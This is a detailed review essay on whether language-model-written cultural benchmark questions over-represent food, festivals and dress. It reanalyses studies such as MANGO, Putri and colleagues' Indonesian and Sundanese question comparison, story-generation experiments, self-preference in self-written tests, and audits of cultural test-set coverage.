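The three models' errors were strongly correlated. For each model, van Liemt and colleagues made an error matrix, a table with nine rows for the countries and 11 columns for the facets. Each cell holds the model's share minus the residents' share. Residents gave architecture in Japan 55.6%, so if a model gave it 12%, the cell would hold −43.6 percentage points. The correlations between pairs of matrices were 0.968, 0.971 and 0.977. The researchers read this as evidence of a bias that all three models share and that probably comes from similar training data.

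However, every error matrix subtracts the same human numbers. Those numbers vary enormously, from 0% for several facets to 55.6% for architecture in Japan, and they leave the same pattern in every matrix. If the models' shares vary independently of each other and of the human shares, the expected correlation between two models' errors is roughly:

H² ÷ (H² + s²)

H is the standard deviation of the human shares, and s is the standard deviation of each model's shares. Across the 99 cells, H is about 12.6 percentage points. If two models' shares strayed from an even split by about 2 points in unrelated ways, their errors would still have a correlation of about 0.975.

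One would expect correlations of 0.97 from any models that write long, wide-ranging descriptions, even if they don't favor the same topics. The models may well have a common bias, but to show it the researchers would need to correlate the models' own shares, without subtracting the human ones.

The study's results for single facets are a little more informative because they compare countries within a facet, which removes the very large gap between architecture and everything else. The average correlation fell to 0.82 in these comparisons, and it was only 0.35 for events, which include festivals, weddings, funerals and public holidays. If the models shared a tendency to focus on festivals, they should have made similar errors on events, but they differed most on this facet.

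### The tourist gaze

*Cultural Authenticity* explains the models' errors with the "tourist gaze", a term from the sociologist John Urry. In this view, outsiders focus on what is exotic or easy to consume and overlook the ordinary norms that matter to residents. If outsiders wrote much of the text about a country, a model trained on it would describe the country as a visitor would.

The explanation is plausible, but the survey results fit it poorly. Residents named the Eiffel Tower, the Colosseum and the temple of Borobudur, which any guidebook would list. The researchers also count social customs among the exotic topics that models favour, yet customs were the residents' second most common answer. They did not trace any model's output to tourist writing. Raters' preference for familiar-sounding text, known as typicality bias, could produce the same descriptions even if locals had written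 the training data.

Some support comes from image models. In *Back to the Communities* (2025), participants who assessed AI-generated images of cultures said the outsider's view in them probably came from sources such as tourist photographs and humanitarian campaigns. They also noticed an American slant, including US school buses in other countries and Americanised versions of Mexico's Day of the Dead. Their explanations were informed guesses about the training data, and pictures may draw on tourism more than text does.

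Qadri and colleagues give firmer evidence of an outside view because they counted themes the same way for every place. They had a language model write 2,500 descriptions of 50 cities, and three people coded each description for themes. The culture theme covered art, architecture, museums and language, while the economy theme covered business, growth and poverty. Eight of the ten cities with the most culture in their descriptions were Western, and nine of the ten with the least were in Africa or Asia. On the economy theme, seven of the top ten were in Africa or Asia.

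This outsider's view of Africa looks more like a development report than a tourist's impression. In a second experiment, Qadri and colleagues asked for travel recommendations, where a tourist's view would be natural. None of the 280 responses suggested a city in West, East or Central Africa, and South Asian cities came up mainly when the user mentioned an interest in spirituality. The topics a model raises thus depend on both the place and the task. A probe set could look balanced when averaged over many countries even if its items on one region were all about temples and those on another were all about trade.

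### MANGO and its talk of families

An older collection appears to contradict the charge of concentration. In January 2024, Nguyen, Razniewski and Weikum (2024), in *Cultural Commonsense Knowledge for Intercultural Dialogues*, used GPT-3.5 to build MANGO, a set of about 167,000 assertions about cultural beliefs, norms and habits. One says that people in Japan rarely tip and may find tipping rude. The researchers wanted to help chatbots in conversations between people from different cultures, and they published a list of the 16 commonest concepts:

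| Group | Concepts and number of assertions | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Family, marriage and gender | Family 372, marriage 285, family structure 234, gender roles 200 | 1,091 |
| Manners | Hospitality 349, personal space 338 | 687 |
| Food and drink | Tea 352, food 149, spicy food 148 | 649 |
| Dress | Traditional clothing 180 | 180 |
| Work | Fishing 132 | 132 |
| Other | Education 228, public transportation 193, music 183, time 174, communication 147 | 925 |

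The grouping is an interpretation. Fishing, for example, could be a pastime as easily as a job. Even so, family life and manners come well ahead of food and dress. The list includes no festivals and nothing about law or religion.

The list is a poor test of what GPT-3.5 would choose, though, because the researchers supplied the concept for about 80% of the raw assertions. One kind of prompt gave the model a concept, such as chopsticks, and asked for assertions about it in different cultures, which produced 468,543 raw assertions. The other kind gave the model a culture, such as Japan, and let it choose the concept, which produced 115,220.

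The initial concepts came from two existing databases. ConceptNet collects general knowledge that people entered by hand, and Candle contains cultural statements extracted from web pages. After cleaning, the two supplied 19,940 concepts. GPT-3.5's answers to the culture prompts contained another 11,256 new concepts, which the researchers fed back to it as concept prompts. Just over a third of the concepts in the concept prompts therefore came from the model, but the published list doesn't separate them from those supplied by the databases.

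The examples in the prompts may also have influenced the models' choice of topics. Each prompt contained five pairs of assertions, drawn at random from ten human-written pairs. One pair contrasted rice as a staple food in East Asia with rice as a side dish in Europe. Examples like this encourage a model to choose concepts on which cultures differ, such as personal space, and leave out those on which they agree.

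The counts measure how many different assertions the model made about a subject, not how often it raised the subject. Nguyen, Razniewski and Weikum ran every concept prompt the same number of times and then merged assertions that meant the same thing, so nine versions of the statement about tipping in Japan became one. A high count for family means that the model made many different statements about families around the world. Some concepts also had more chances to accumulate assertions, because the seed lists contained near-synonyms such as "tea", "drinking tea" and "tea drinking", each with its own prompts.

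The list also covers only about 2% of the collection, with 3,664 assertions across its 16 concepts. Many statements about families fit under "family", but statements about food can be spread over thousands of concepts, because every dish, drink and utensil can have its own entry. Food could therefore be the largest subject in MANGO without any single dish appearing on the list.

MANGO does not include a count of topics in the 115,220 assertions from its culture prompts, though one would be much more useful. It does show that even a model from 2023 could write a great deal about families and manners when asked. If model-written probe sets leave these subjects out, it is probably not because models have nothing to write about them.

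### What changes from country to country in stories

Stories also show what a model chooses to include, because a writer has to fill in details that the prompt doesn't mention. In *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, Rettberg and Wigers (2025) asked GPT-4o mini only for a 1,500-word "potential" Egyptian story, French story, and so on, and collected 50 for each of 236 countries.

The 11,800 stories contained national symbols, but most had the same plot, in which the main character lives in or returns to a small town and settles a minor conflict by reconnecting with tradition and organising community events. The stories are better evidence than MANGO of a concentration on food, festivals and dress, since tradition and community events are close to festivals. However, they come from a single small model, and a village celebration is a convenient way to end a story. The same model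 might choose festivals less often if it were writing exam questions.

The bias towards tradition may be stronger for some countries than for others. *BIASEDTALES-ML* (2026) cites an earlier analysis of children's stories in which Rooein and colleagues found that those about non-Western children emphasised traditional themes more often than modern ones.

Bhatt, Vijay and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Cultural Localization in AI-Generated Stories*, examined which words in a story change with the nationality of its intended readers. They asked five models for stories on 125 topics, such as honesty and corruption, for children of 193 nationalities. With five stories per prompt, each model wrote 120,625 stories. Because the topics were fixed, the experiment shows how a model makes a story look Indian or Brazilian, but not what it would choose to write about.

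The researchers trained a classifier to guess a story's nationality from its text. On GPT-4o mini's stories it scored 0.968, on a scale where 1 is perfect and random guessing gives 0.005. They then ranked words by how strongly each was associated with a nationality and hid the highest-ranked words a few at a time. Once they had hidden the top 11% of the vocabulary, the classifier did no better than chance. For the other four models, the figure ranged from 9% to 17%. Hiding random words lowered the score much more slowly.

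The published examples of these words are mostly names and sports. A boy is called Timmy in an American story, Liwei in a Chinese one and Arjun in an Indian one. He loves baseball in America, cricket in India and hockey in Canada. His school is called Maplewood in Canada and Sakura in Japan. In a South Korean story that has nothing to do with clothes, the school is called Hanbok, after the traditional dress.

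Bhatt and colleagues did not count how many of the words were names, foods, garments or festivals, so their results can't show whether visible markers dominate. They compared the words with a list of known national stereotypes and found few matches. Even for Australia, which had the highest rate in GPT-4o mini's stories, fewer than 2% of the words were on the list. But the list would not include most first names and school names, even when they are superficial signs of a culture.

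The researchers also tested whether the stories shared a template by comparing their four-word sequences before and after hiding the national words. For GPT-4o mini, hiding these words raised the average overlap between stories on the same topic for different nationalities from 1.6% to 2.1%. Hiding the same number of random words lowered it to 0.8%, so the stories do share some wording apart from the national details. But a 2% overlap is small, and two stories can have the same plot without sharing four-word sequences, or share common phrases but have different plots. Rettberg and Wigers's finding about plots is better evidence that the stories are alike.

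If models write probes in the same way, a set covering 50 countries might mostly repeat the same questions with the names changed. For example, a question about a guest who arrives late for dinner could be about Timmy in one version and Arjun in another, with the same answer in both. Every version would be counted under etiquette, so coverage of this less visible domain would look good even though the questions tested nothing specific to any country.

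### The nearest evidence on questions

Two studies come closer to question writing, but neither lets a model choose its topics and then counts them. Borah, Jin and Mihalcea (2025), in *The Curious Case of Curiosity across Human Cultures and LLMs*, asked six models to rank 16 topics by how much they would interest people in each of 18 countries. The topics came from Yahoo! Answers, a question-and-answer website.

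Models often put family and relationships first. GPT-5 did so for nine of the 18 countries, and Llama 3 70B did so for 16. This agrees with the MANGO list and suggests that models don't treat kinship as a minor part of culture. But the 16 topics include nothing on food, festivals, law or religion, so the results don't show whether models would put family ahead of koshari or Diwali. Choosing "family" from a list is also easier than producing it unprompted.

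Borah and colleagues report that people's priorities were different, with arts, beauty and business near the top. They ranked topics by the number of questions people had posted on each, but the rankings look unreliable. India and Australia have the same top four topics, in alphabetical order: arts and humanities, beauty and style, business and finance, and cars and transportation. This suggests that several topics tied and were sorted alphabetically by default. Some countries also had very few questions, such as Thailand and Vietnam with 52 each.

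The other study, *Investigating the Influence of Prompt and Response Languages on LLM Content Generation*, includes 20 freely written questions about culture. Nguyen, Tieu and colleagues (2026) had a system called Tulu AI write them as prompts for five models in English and Norwegian. They were interested in the length and wording of the answers, so they published the questions without analysing their topics.

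Anyone could sort those 20 questions by hand, but 20 is too few for a precise estimate. If five of them concerned food, festivals or dress, the estimated share would be 25%, with a margin of error of about 19 percentage points. With 1,000 independently written questions, which a model can produce in an afternoon, the margin would shrink to about 3 points. It would be harder to give human writers the same open instruction and have coders label both sets without knowing who wrote each question.

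## What models write when the topic is fixed

When people and a model write questions on the same topics, differences between their questions can't come from the choice of topic, so the comparison tests depth instead of breadth. Breadth is the range of topics a probe set covers, and depth is how much knowledge its items require beyond what an outsider could guess.

In *Can LLM Generate Culturally Relevant Commonsense QA Data?*, Putri, Haznitrama and colleagues (2024) made this comparison in Indonesian and in Sundanese, a regional language of Indonesia with 34 million speakers. They used GPT-4 Turbo in late 2023, so the results don't cover its successors.

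### The same 750 concepts

The team fixed five categories (culinary, place, culture, history and activity), and one person listed 150 concepts for each, such as duck or lime leaves. Twelve native speakers, six per language, then wrote questions from their own knowledge, with two people working on each concept in each language. Five other people answered every question, and the team dropped any question that more than three of them marked as ambiguous.

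GPT-4 Turbo received the same categories and concepts, so the topic shares were equal at the start. For each concept it wrote a question, five options and an answer. The team deleted duplicates and questions that did not mention the concept, which left 2,246 model-written questions and 2,997 human-written ones. The deletions may have removed a larger share of some categories than of others.

The five categories don't include kinship, law or religion, so the study can't show whether people or GPT-4 Turbo would have covered those domains. It can show how deeply both went into the topics they were given.

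### Crackers, harvests and mountains

Putri and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo tended to ask about popular or general things, while people drew on their own backgrounds. These are four of the pairs they published, in shortened translation:

| Concept | GPT-4 Turbo's question and answer | Human question and answer |
|---|---|---|
| Crackers | What are crackers usually made of? Tapioca flour | What are *rambak* crackers made of? Animal skin |
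| Harvest | What do people do when the harvest season arrives? Pick the crops | What do villagers do after a successful harvest? Hold a *syukuran*, a thanksgiving gathering |
| Mountain | Where are mountains usually found? In the highlands | What is the highest mountain in Indonesia? Jaya Wijaya |
| Era | Which era followed the Cold War? The post-Cold War era | How long did the New Order last in Indonesia? 32 years |

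Both cracker questions ask about ingredients, and any taxonomy with a food category would group them together. But the model's question tests the rule that crackers are usually made of some kind of flour, and *rambak*, the cracker in the human question, is an exception. Someone who knows only the rule would probably choose rice flour, one of the wrong options in the human question. The human question can therefore separate people who know this cracker from people who know about crackers in general.

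The harvest questions differ in subject as well as depth. GPT-4 Turbo's version would suit any farming country. The human version leads to a gathering where neighbours give thanks, so it touches on religion even though its category is "activity". A shallow question can therefore leave out a less visible domain of culture, such as religion, without changing the number of questions counted under each topic.

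The human questions about the mountain and the New Order are more specific to Indonesia than the model's, but they are still trivia rather than thick descriptions. These pairs suggest that people wrote more local questions than GPT-4 Turbo did. However, Putri and colleagues picked them as illustrations and did not grade every question for depth, so the share of general questions in each set is unknown.

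In *TALES* (2025), readers in India noticed a similar vagueness in model-written stories. They objected to "Kolkata fish curry" where a local writer would name the dish, and to "rangoli", a pan-Indian word for decorative floor art, where people in Kolkata say "alpana".

### What the word counts can show

Across the full sets, Putri and colleagues counted 8,596 unique words in the human questions and 6,677 in the model's. About 65% of the model's vocabulary also appeared in the human questions, but only about 40% of the human vocabulary appeared in the model's. Words that only people used include *cimol*, a street snack made of tapioca flour.

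The human set has a third more questions, and a larger set will usually contain more distinct words even if its writers are no more inventive. The published figures are also inconsistent. The number of shared words should be the same whichever set's percentage is used to calculate it, but 39.75% of 8,596 is 3,417 and 65.48% of 6,677 is 4,372.

The two totals, 8,596 and 6,677, are probably counts of distinct pairs of adjacent words, not of single words. They fit the overlap that Putri and colleagues report for such pairs, since 12.41% of 8,596 and 15.98% of 6,677 both come to 1,067.

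The human set has 1.33 times as many questions as the model's, which could explain almost all of the difference in word-pair totals, which differ by a factor of 1.29. The percentages for single words imply a human vocabulary 1.65 times as large as the model's (65.48 ÷ 39.75). The number of questions alone could hardly explain that, because vocabulary grows more slowly than text. Longer human questions might explain part of it.

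A later study gives a clearer comparison because its human sets were smaller than the models'. Pranida, Genadi and Koto (2025), in *Synthetic Data Generation for Culturally Nuanced Commonsense Reasoning in Low-Resource Languages*, had native speakers and six models write five-sentence stories in Javanese and Sundanese. All of them worked from the same 12 topics, including weddings, death and family relationships. The Sundanese results for three of the models were:

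| Writer | Stories | Distinct words | Variety within short passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | 594 | 4,693 | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o | 1,000 | 3,444 | 0.82 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1,000 | 3,898 | 0.80 |
| Mixtral | 1,000 | 4,584 | 0.71 |

The last column is the average share of distinct words in a window that moves through the text, so it doesn't depend on the size of the set. GPT-4o almost matched people on this measure, but it used about a quarter fewer distinct words overall, even though it wrote far more stories. Someone reading the whole set would keep seeing the same words, though they would notice little difference in a single story.

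A large vocabulary isn't evidence of depth. Mixtral used more distinct words than the other five models, but 16 of its 100 most frequent words were loanwords, and native speakers checked 50 of its Sundanese stories and judged none of them correct.

### One animal for many

In a separate test, GPT-4 Turbo adapted questions from CommonsenseQA, an English set with many American references, to suit Indonesia. Putri and colleagues checked 158 of the 1,855 adapted questions and judged 95.6% of the new concepts correct. Most needed only translation, but 19 needed a substitute, and the model got 16 of those right. It replaced snow with volcanic ash, for example, and a beaver with a Komodo dragon.

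Across the full set, GPT-4 Turbo repeatedly used the Komodo dragon as the replacement concept. Each substitution could make sense on its own, so a reviewer who checked questions one at a time would have no reason to reject it. A topic count wouldn't reveal the repetition either, since one animal had replaced another. Putri and colleagues suggest that the cause was the model's limited knowledge of Indonesia or the lack of close Indonesian equivalents for some English concepts.

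The clustering shows that a model can repeat itself within a topic, which a category list does not prevent. The English questions supplied the subjects, so the clustering is not evidence of what GPT-4 Turbo would choose when writing from scratch.

### Higher scores on the model's questions

Twelve models, including GPT-4 Turbo, answered the questions that people and GPT-4 Turbo had written from the shared concepts. They generally scored higher on GPT-4 Turbo's questions. The gap was widest for MistralOrca, a small model trained mainly on English, and tended to narrow as models improved, particularly for OpenAI's GPT models. Questions about food were among the hardest and those about activities and places among the easiest, so a set with many food questions is not necessarily easy.

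Mistakes in the model-written questions don't seem to explain the gap. In a sample of 300, 31% of the Indonesian questions and 49% of the Sundanese ones contained an error, often a typing mistake or an awkward phrase. Nearly a third of the Sundanese questions also had answer options in the wrong language. Options in Indonesian may have made some of these questions easier, because the models scored 10 to 20 points higher in that language. But scores changed little when the researchers corrected the sample.

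Other possible explanations are that the content is easier for any model, that GPT-4 Turbo lacked the knowledge to write harder questions, or that models have an advantage on questions that they or a related model wrote.

#### Easier content

The best evidence that model-written questions are easier even for unrelated models comes from reading comprehension. Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025), in *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, used GPT-4 Turbo to write new versions of two human-written tests, one on negation and one on quantities. Five models then answered both versions. The table gives their scores out of 100, first on the human-written questions and then on the model-written ones:

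| Model tested | Negation | Quantities |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, which wrote the questions | 76.7 → 79.7 | 59.3 → 81.8 |
| GPT-4o | 69.8 → 84.1 | 61.7 → 84.8 |
| o3-mini | 72.4 → 83.1 | 74.3 → 90.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.0 → 81.4 | 50.5 → 74.6 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 70.7 → 76.3 | 57.9 → 75.8 |

All five models scored higher on the model-written questions. GPT-4 Turbo's familiarity with its own questions is unlikely to be the main cause, because GPT-4 Turbo gained less than three of the other models on negation and less than both GPT-4o and Llama on quantities.

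In a blind comparison, researchers in the field judged the model-written questions valid slightly more often than the human-written ones. Gill and colleagues suggest that the model followed the instructions closely but lacked the creativity of human writers. Their selection may also have contributed to the higher rate, since they kept a model-written question only if at least two of three people gave the same answer.

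A similar difference could arise in cultural probes. The model's cracker question is about food, mentions crackers and has a correct answer, which is all that Putri and colleagues required. A reviewer would need a separate standard for depth to reject it.

#### Limits of the generator's knowledge

A model whose training data never mentioned *rambak* crackers can't write a question about them, so its test won't detect that gap or others like it. Chiu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) warn more generally in *CulturalTeaming* that model-generated cultural benchmarks may reproduce the biases they are meant to measure.

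But ignorance can't fully explain why GPT-4 Turbo's questions were general. It answered roughly 90% of the human-written Indonesian questions correctly when given answer options, so it recognised much of what people had asked about. Its accuracy fell to 75% on a random sample of 100 of those questions without options. Putri and colleagues found that most of the wrong answers were too general. When asked which dishes people eat with chopsticks, the model listed Japanese, Korean and Chinese food and left out Indonesian noodle dishes. A question writer has no options to choose from either, so the lower figure probably better reflects the knowledge GPT-4 Turbo could use when writing.

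*TALES* directly tested the difference between having cultural knowledge and using it. People from 71 places in India marked mistakes in 540 stories by six models and found an average of 5.4 per story. In one story, a woman was called "Phuphaji", which means the husband of a father's sister. The researchers turned the mistakes into 1,683 questions, which GPT-4.1 drafted and people checked.

On average, the models answered 77% of the English questions correctly. On questions based on their own mistakes, GPT-4.1 got 75.7% right and Gemini 2.5 Pro got 78.0%. The models evidently had much of the knowledge but failed to apply it while writing. However, a question about where a statue stands makes clear which fact to check, and there is no such cue when writing a story. Average accuracy was about 17 percentage points lower in Indian languages, so missing knowledge probably explains more of the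 mistakes there.

#### Models tested on their own questions

Testing a model on questions it wrote is circular. The questions may suit the model's strengths, the wording may be familiar to it, and it may repeat any mistake it made in the answer key.

Yuan, Li and colleagues (*Silencer*, 2025) measured this advantage for seven models. They divided each model's score by the average score of all seven, first on a test the model had written and then on a human-made one. They then subtracted the second ratio from the first. The advantage averaged 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. A model that was average on the human-made test would thus typically score about 10% above average on its own test in mathematics and about 6% above average in language understanding.

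Wrong answer keys accounted for 67% of the effect in mathematics and 80% in language understanding. The subjects of the questions accounted for 18% and 11%, and the writing style for the rest. These shares are approximate, partly because one of the measurements used another model instead of human annotators.

GPT-4 Turbo wrote a question for the Indonesian set with a wrong answer key that could favor the model itself. The question asks which dance is traditional in Bali and offers both Pendet and Kecak. Both are Balinese, but only Kecak is marked correct. If GPT-4 Turbo chose Kecak again when tested, it would get the point, while a Balinese person who chose Pendet would not.

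Self-written tests can change which model ranks first. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each write texts for translation and grade the results. Each model ranked itself first. A smaller bias remained when an independent program graded the results. The effect was strongest in languages with little training data, where each model's texts were repetitive in their own way, which is a particular concern for cultural probes in languages such as Sundanese.

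The scores in the study by Putri and colleagues don't look like a simple case of this advantage, because the gap was narrow for the GPT models and widest for MistralOrca, but they don't rule it out. GPT-4 Turbo already scored about 90% on the human-written Indonesian questions, so it could gain at most about 10 points. MistralOrca also isn't fully independent of the GPT models, because its developers trained it on answers from GPT-4.

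Researchers can check for circularity by including questions that no model wrote. *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* (2026) used DeepSeek-V4-Flash to write reading questions and treated them as a possible source of bias in favour of DeepSeek's models. It therefore also used 10,389 existing human-written questions to see whether the same patterns appeared in both sets.

### Whether newer models write deeper questions

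In the full comparison, people and a model wrote cultural questions from the same concepts, and other models answered both sets. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated this with a newer model, so whether the gap in difficulty persists is unknown. The closest evidence is mixed.

GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, which are newer than GPT-4 Turbo, did well in the study by Pranida and colleagues. Native speakers judged 96% of GPT-4o's sampled Sundanese stories culturally relevant, the same share as for human stories. For Javanese, the figures were 68% for GPT-4o and 66% for human stories. But relevance is an easy standard to meet, and the question about tapioca crackers would also meet it. Only 80% of GPT-4o's Sundanese stories were correct. The models also relied almost entirely on two forms of address, *Pak* and *Bu*, though Javanese has a system of speech levels to mark rank. Pranida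 and colleagues give no matching count for the human stories.

People who tried to use models for *Global PIQA* (2025), a test of everyday knowledge in more than 100 languages, were less satisfied. Sixteen of its 146 groups of contributors started from model-written drafts and had to prompt carefully to avoid easy, generic examples. Two groups reported keeping 14.6% and 22.0% of their drafts. A Tamil group found the output "consistently inadequate". The published results don't show whether model help made items easier or harder, because only 4.1% of the main culture-specific set involved such help and those items aren't scored separately.

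*From Model to Classroom* (2025) found that model-written Portuguese multiple-choice questions were about as difficult for students as human-written ones, although the wrong options in the human-written questions were more tempting. That result may not carry over to models. *Do LLMs and Humans Find the Same Questions Difficult?* (2025) found that on Japanese quizzes, models' accuracy dropped sharply when the answer had no Wikipedia entry, while people's barely changed. Local questions like the one about *rambak* crackers could therefore be easy for residents and hard for models. A model-written set that avoids such questions could seem equally difficult to people but be much easier for models.

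Multiple-choice tests may no longer show the gap for the strongest models. Some now average more than 90% on *Global PIQA*, where each question in the culture-specific set has only two options. Open questions leave more room for differences. In *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026), the best of eight models, Gemini 2.0 Flash, averaged only 4.3 out of 8 on them. An automated judge gave the answers significantly higher marks for accuracy and richness than native experts did, so people would still need to do the marking in a comparison of depth.

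## What existing cultural test sets cover and omit

There are now hundreds of published cultural test sets. Three reviews are relevant to the claim that cultural test items concentrate on food, festivals and dress. A 2024 survey sorted papers by subject, a 2025 critique sorted test sets by how they treat culture, and a 2026 audit sorted test sets by category and world region. None of the three counts individual questions or compares model-written sets with human-written ones. The best evidence on those points comes from the few sets that publish their own topic counts.

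### Papers on values outnumber papers on food

Adilazuarda and colleagues collected 90 papers from 2020 to 2024 and sorted them using the 21 semantic domains from linguistics. They list papers under only four of those domains and under a heading they added for names. A paper can appear under more than one heading.

| Heading | Papers listed |
|---|---|
| Emotions and values | 25 |
| Social and political relations | 16 |
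| Food and drink | 10 |
| Basic actions and technology | 8 |
| Names | 3 |

No papers appear under kinship, as the charge would predict, but none appear under clothing either, and far fewer appear under food than under values. This scheme has no separate domains for law, work, religious practice or etiquette, so we can't tell from the list whether researchers neglected them.

A count of papers can also differ greatly from a count of questions, because each paper counts once however many questions it has. Among the ten food papers, FORK (Palta and Rudinger, 2023) has 184 questions, all about food, while the Indonesian and Sundanese comparison by Putri and colleagues has more than 5,000 questions in five categories, only one of which is food.

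The 25 papers on emotions and values don't fill the gap on kinship or law. Research on values usually compares a model's answers to moral or social questions with those of a population. A model could answer questions about family duty as most Egyptians would and still be unable to explain how Egyptian law divides an estate.

The second gap the survey names is "aboutness", the topics that people within a culture consider relevant, which few researchers had studied. Anyone defending a reference distribution would need this kind of information to help show how much of a test on Egypt should concern food and how much should concern inheritance.

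### 277 test sets in 14 categories

The audit by Al Ghussin and colleagues is much larger and more recent. They took 65 test sets from earlier collections and found another 212 by searching research archives and data repositories. Two of the researchers assigned each set to one or more of the 14 categories adapted from the Cultural Taxonomy.

The published list of sets by category has 36 entries under norms and morals, 68 under the four values categories together, and 32 under knowledge. Concepts, the category that includes cuisines and holidays, has 21. Relationship, the category for family ties, has the fewest, with seven. The list must be incomplete, because it has only 247 entries for 277 sets, even though sets with several labels appear more than once.

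The researchers also divided the world into 19 regions, which gave 266 combinations of category and region. They called these combinations cells and looked for cells that had web text but no test set. They found 56, or 21% of the total, and reported that the gaps were concentrated in the social and values categories. The picture changes somewhat when the gaps are compared with the number of cells in each group:

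| Categories | Cells | Cells with no test set | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | 19 | 10 | 53% |
| Communicative goals | 19 | 10 | 53% |
| Four values categories | 76 | 18 | 24% |
| Other eight categories | 152 | 18 | 12% |
| All | 266 | 56 | 21% |

The values categories have many gaps mainly because there are four of them, and their gap rate is only slightly above average. The rate is much further above average in the two social categories, context (the setting in which people speak or act) and communicative goals (what they are trying to achieve). Both are close to etiquette, since the polite thing to say depends on the occasion and the purpose.

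Coverage depends at least as much on region as on topic. No test set covers the Caribbean in 11 of the 14 categories, Central America in 10, Central Asia in 7 or Middle Africa in 6. These four regions account for 34 of the 56 gaps.

A cell counts as covered if a single test set addresses it, however few questions that set contains. For example, the coders put *CulturalBench* (2024), a set of 1,696 questions about 45 countries and regions, under relationship. Its questions about families could therefore cover the relationship cell for many parts of the world, even if each country has only one or two.

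### Whether the categories can isolate food or law

The audit can't be used to test the charge directly because its categories don't separate food from other subjects. FORK contains only questions about food, but the coders put it under bias, one of the values categories. They put a set on adapting recipes under concepts and a set of restaurant conversations under context. WorldCuisines, which pairs questions with pictures of dishes, appears under concepts, dialects and styles. A count of any one category would miss at least two of these four sets.

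Family life is just as hard to find. BLEnD, a test of everyday knowledge by Myung and colleagues, and *CulturalBench* both have topics for food and family. But the coders put BLEnD under concepts and knowledge, and *CulturalBench* under knowledge and relationship, so the coding misses family in BLEnD and cuisine in *CulturalBench*. The coders had no category for law.

Low agreement between coders adds to the uncertainty, with an average overlap of 43% for benchmarks and a kappa of 0.25 for web topics.

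The coders recorded whether each set was made by people, by people and a language model together, by a model alone, or by automatic extraction from the web. Al Ghussin and colleagues do not report coverage separately for these groups. Comparing the groups would be the most direct way to use their data for this question, though it would still need finer topics than the 14 categories.

### What missing web text can explain

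Test sets might neglect a subject because little has been written about it online, which would leave models little to learn from and people few pages to consult. The audit tested a broad version of this idea with FineWeb and FineWeb-2, two open collections of web text that developers use to train language models. Together they contain 30.9 billion documents.

All 266 cells met the researchers' threshold of at least 50 documents, so at the level of world regions, a complete lack of text can't explain any of the 56 gaps.

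This result is weaker than it appears because of how the researchers counted documents. Their software grouped the documents into topics and divided each topic among all 14 categories according to how well it matched each one. The best match received only 12.4% on average, when an even split would give 7.1%, so a page about football also added a little to kinship-related categories. Under a nearly even split, about 700 documents on any subject would put 50 in every category. Chichewa pages from Malawi fell short in all 14 categories, as expected from a total of 546 documents, or 39 per category.

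The researchers also checked whether wrong labels could have changed the result. In each of 1,000 trials, they kept each topic's label with a probability of 22.4%, the rate at which the labels had matched human judgment, and otherwise replaced it at random. All 266 cells stayed above the threshold in every trial. The finding is robust to labelling errors, but only because almost any set of labels would have produced it.

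The method of counting matters much more for smaller units, such as Arabic in Egypt or Bosnian in Bosnia. The table shows the combinations of category and local language area, first with each topic divided among categories and then with each topic assigned entirely to one:

| Status | Topics divided | One category per topic |
|---|---|---|
| Web text and a test set | 26.5% | 14.5% |
| Web text only | 63.9% | 34.0% |
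| Test set only | 1.9% | 13.9% |
| Neither | 7.7% | 37.6% |

The share of combinations with too little web text can rise from 9.6% to 51.5% depending on a technical choice, so missing text could be either a rare or a common problem for smaller languages.

British English has 1.33 billion documents, more than any other local language area in the audit, but no test set in eight of the 14 categories. A shortage of text can't explain these gaps. Researchers may have seen less need to test models on Britain.

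The amount of text also doesn't show who wrote it. The audit identified regions from web addresses, which are little evidence of where an author lives. For the Caribbean, it found 66.5 million documents in English and 3.6 million in the region's other main languages. A model could learn much from these pages about hotels and beaches but little about how families there share land. The audit has no category that would distinguish these subjects, so missing text remains a possible explanation for particular subjects such as customary law.

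### What a test treats as culture

In *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens*, AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) examine what 20 well-known test sets assume culture is. They distinguish four approaches, which treat culture as knowledge, such as recognising a holiday; as preferences, such as moral attitudes; as something people do in a particular situation; or as a source of stereotypes that a model might repeat. They argue that most of the prominent sets rely on knowledge and preferences, and so reduce culture to fixed facts or survey answers.

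This criticism is more about shallowness than the choice of topics. The review does not sort questions by topic, so it can't show whether questions about food displace questions about kinship.

The review identifies six flaws and marks which sets have them. The totals below are counts of those marks. The review's table lists 21 sets, although its text gives the number examined as 20.

| Flaw | Sets marked |
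|---|---|
| Sources or annotators skewed towards particular groups, such as urban internet users | 20 |
| A few annotators stand for a whole culture | 16 |
| Survey formats oversimplify moral questions | 7 |
| Countries stand for cultures | 6 |
| The majority answer counts as the correct one | 6 |
| Questions lack context | 4 |

The researchers picked the sets by hand and aimed for clear concepts rather than statistical coverage, so these proportions do not describe the whole field. Some of the marks are also debatable. The researchers criticise BBQ and CASA in the text for questions without context, but mark neither for it in the table.

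Treating the majority answer as correct is a particular problem in the less visible domains. NormAd, which tests whether models can judge everyday etiquette in 75 countries, has this flaw, according to the review. Such a test covers the right topic but may omit what a resident would find difficult, such as a custom that grandparents expect and grandchildren ignore. Many of the reviewed sets used expert or native annotators, so this kind of simplification is not limited to model-written tests.

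Both this review and the 2024 survey leave out tests that use images, such as CulturalVQA, which contains questions about pictures of food, clothing and rituals from 11 countries. A question about a photograph has to start from something visible, so reviews limited to text probably make the field as a whole look less focused on visible markers than it is.

### Topic lists and item counts

*CulturalBench* covers 17 topics: clothing, food, entertainment, language and communication, schools, workplace, travel and transport, dating and marriage, family, greeting, dining, gifts, visiting and punctuality, celebrations, politics (which includes law), religion, and a category for others. People wrote the questions with help from a model, and five annotators checked each one. The topics were drawn from the questions, whereas many other teams fix their topics in advance.

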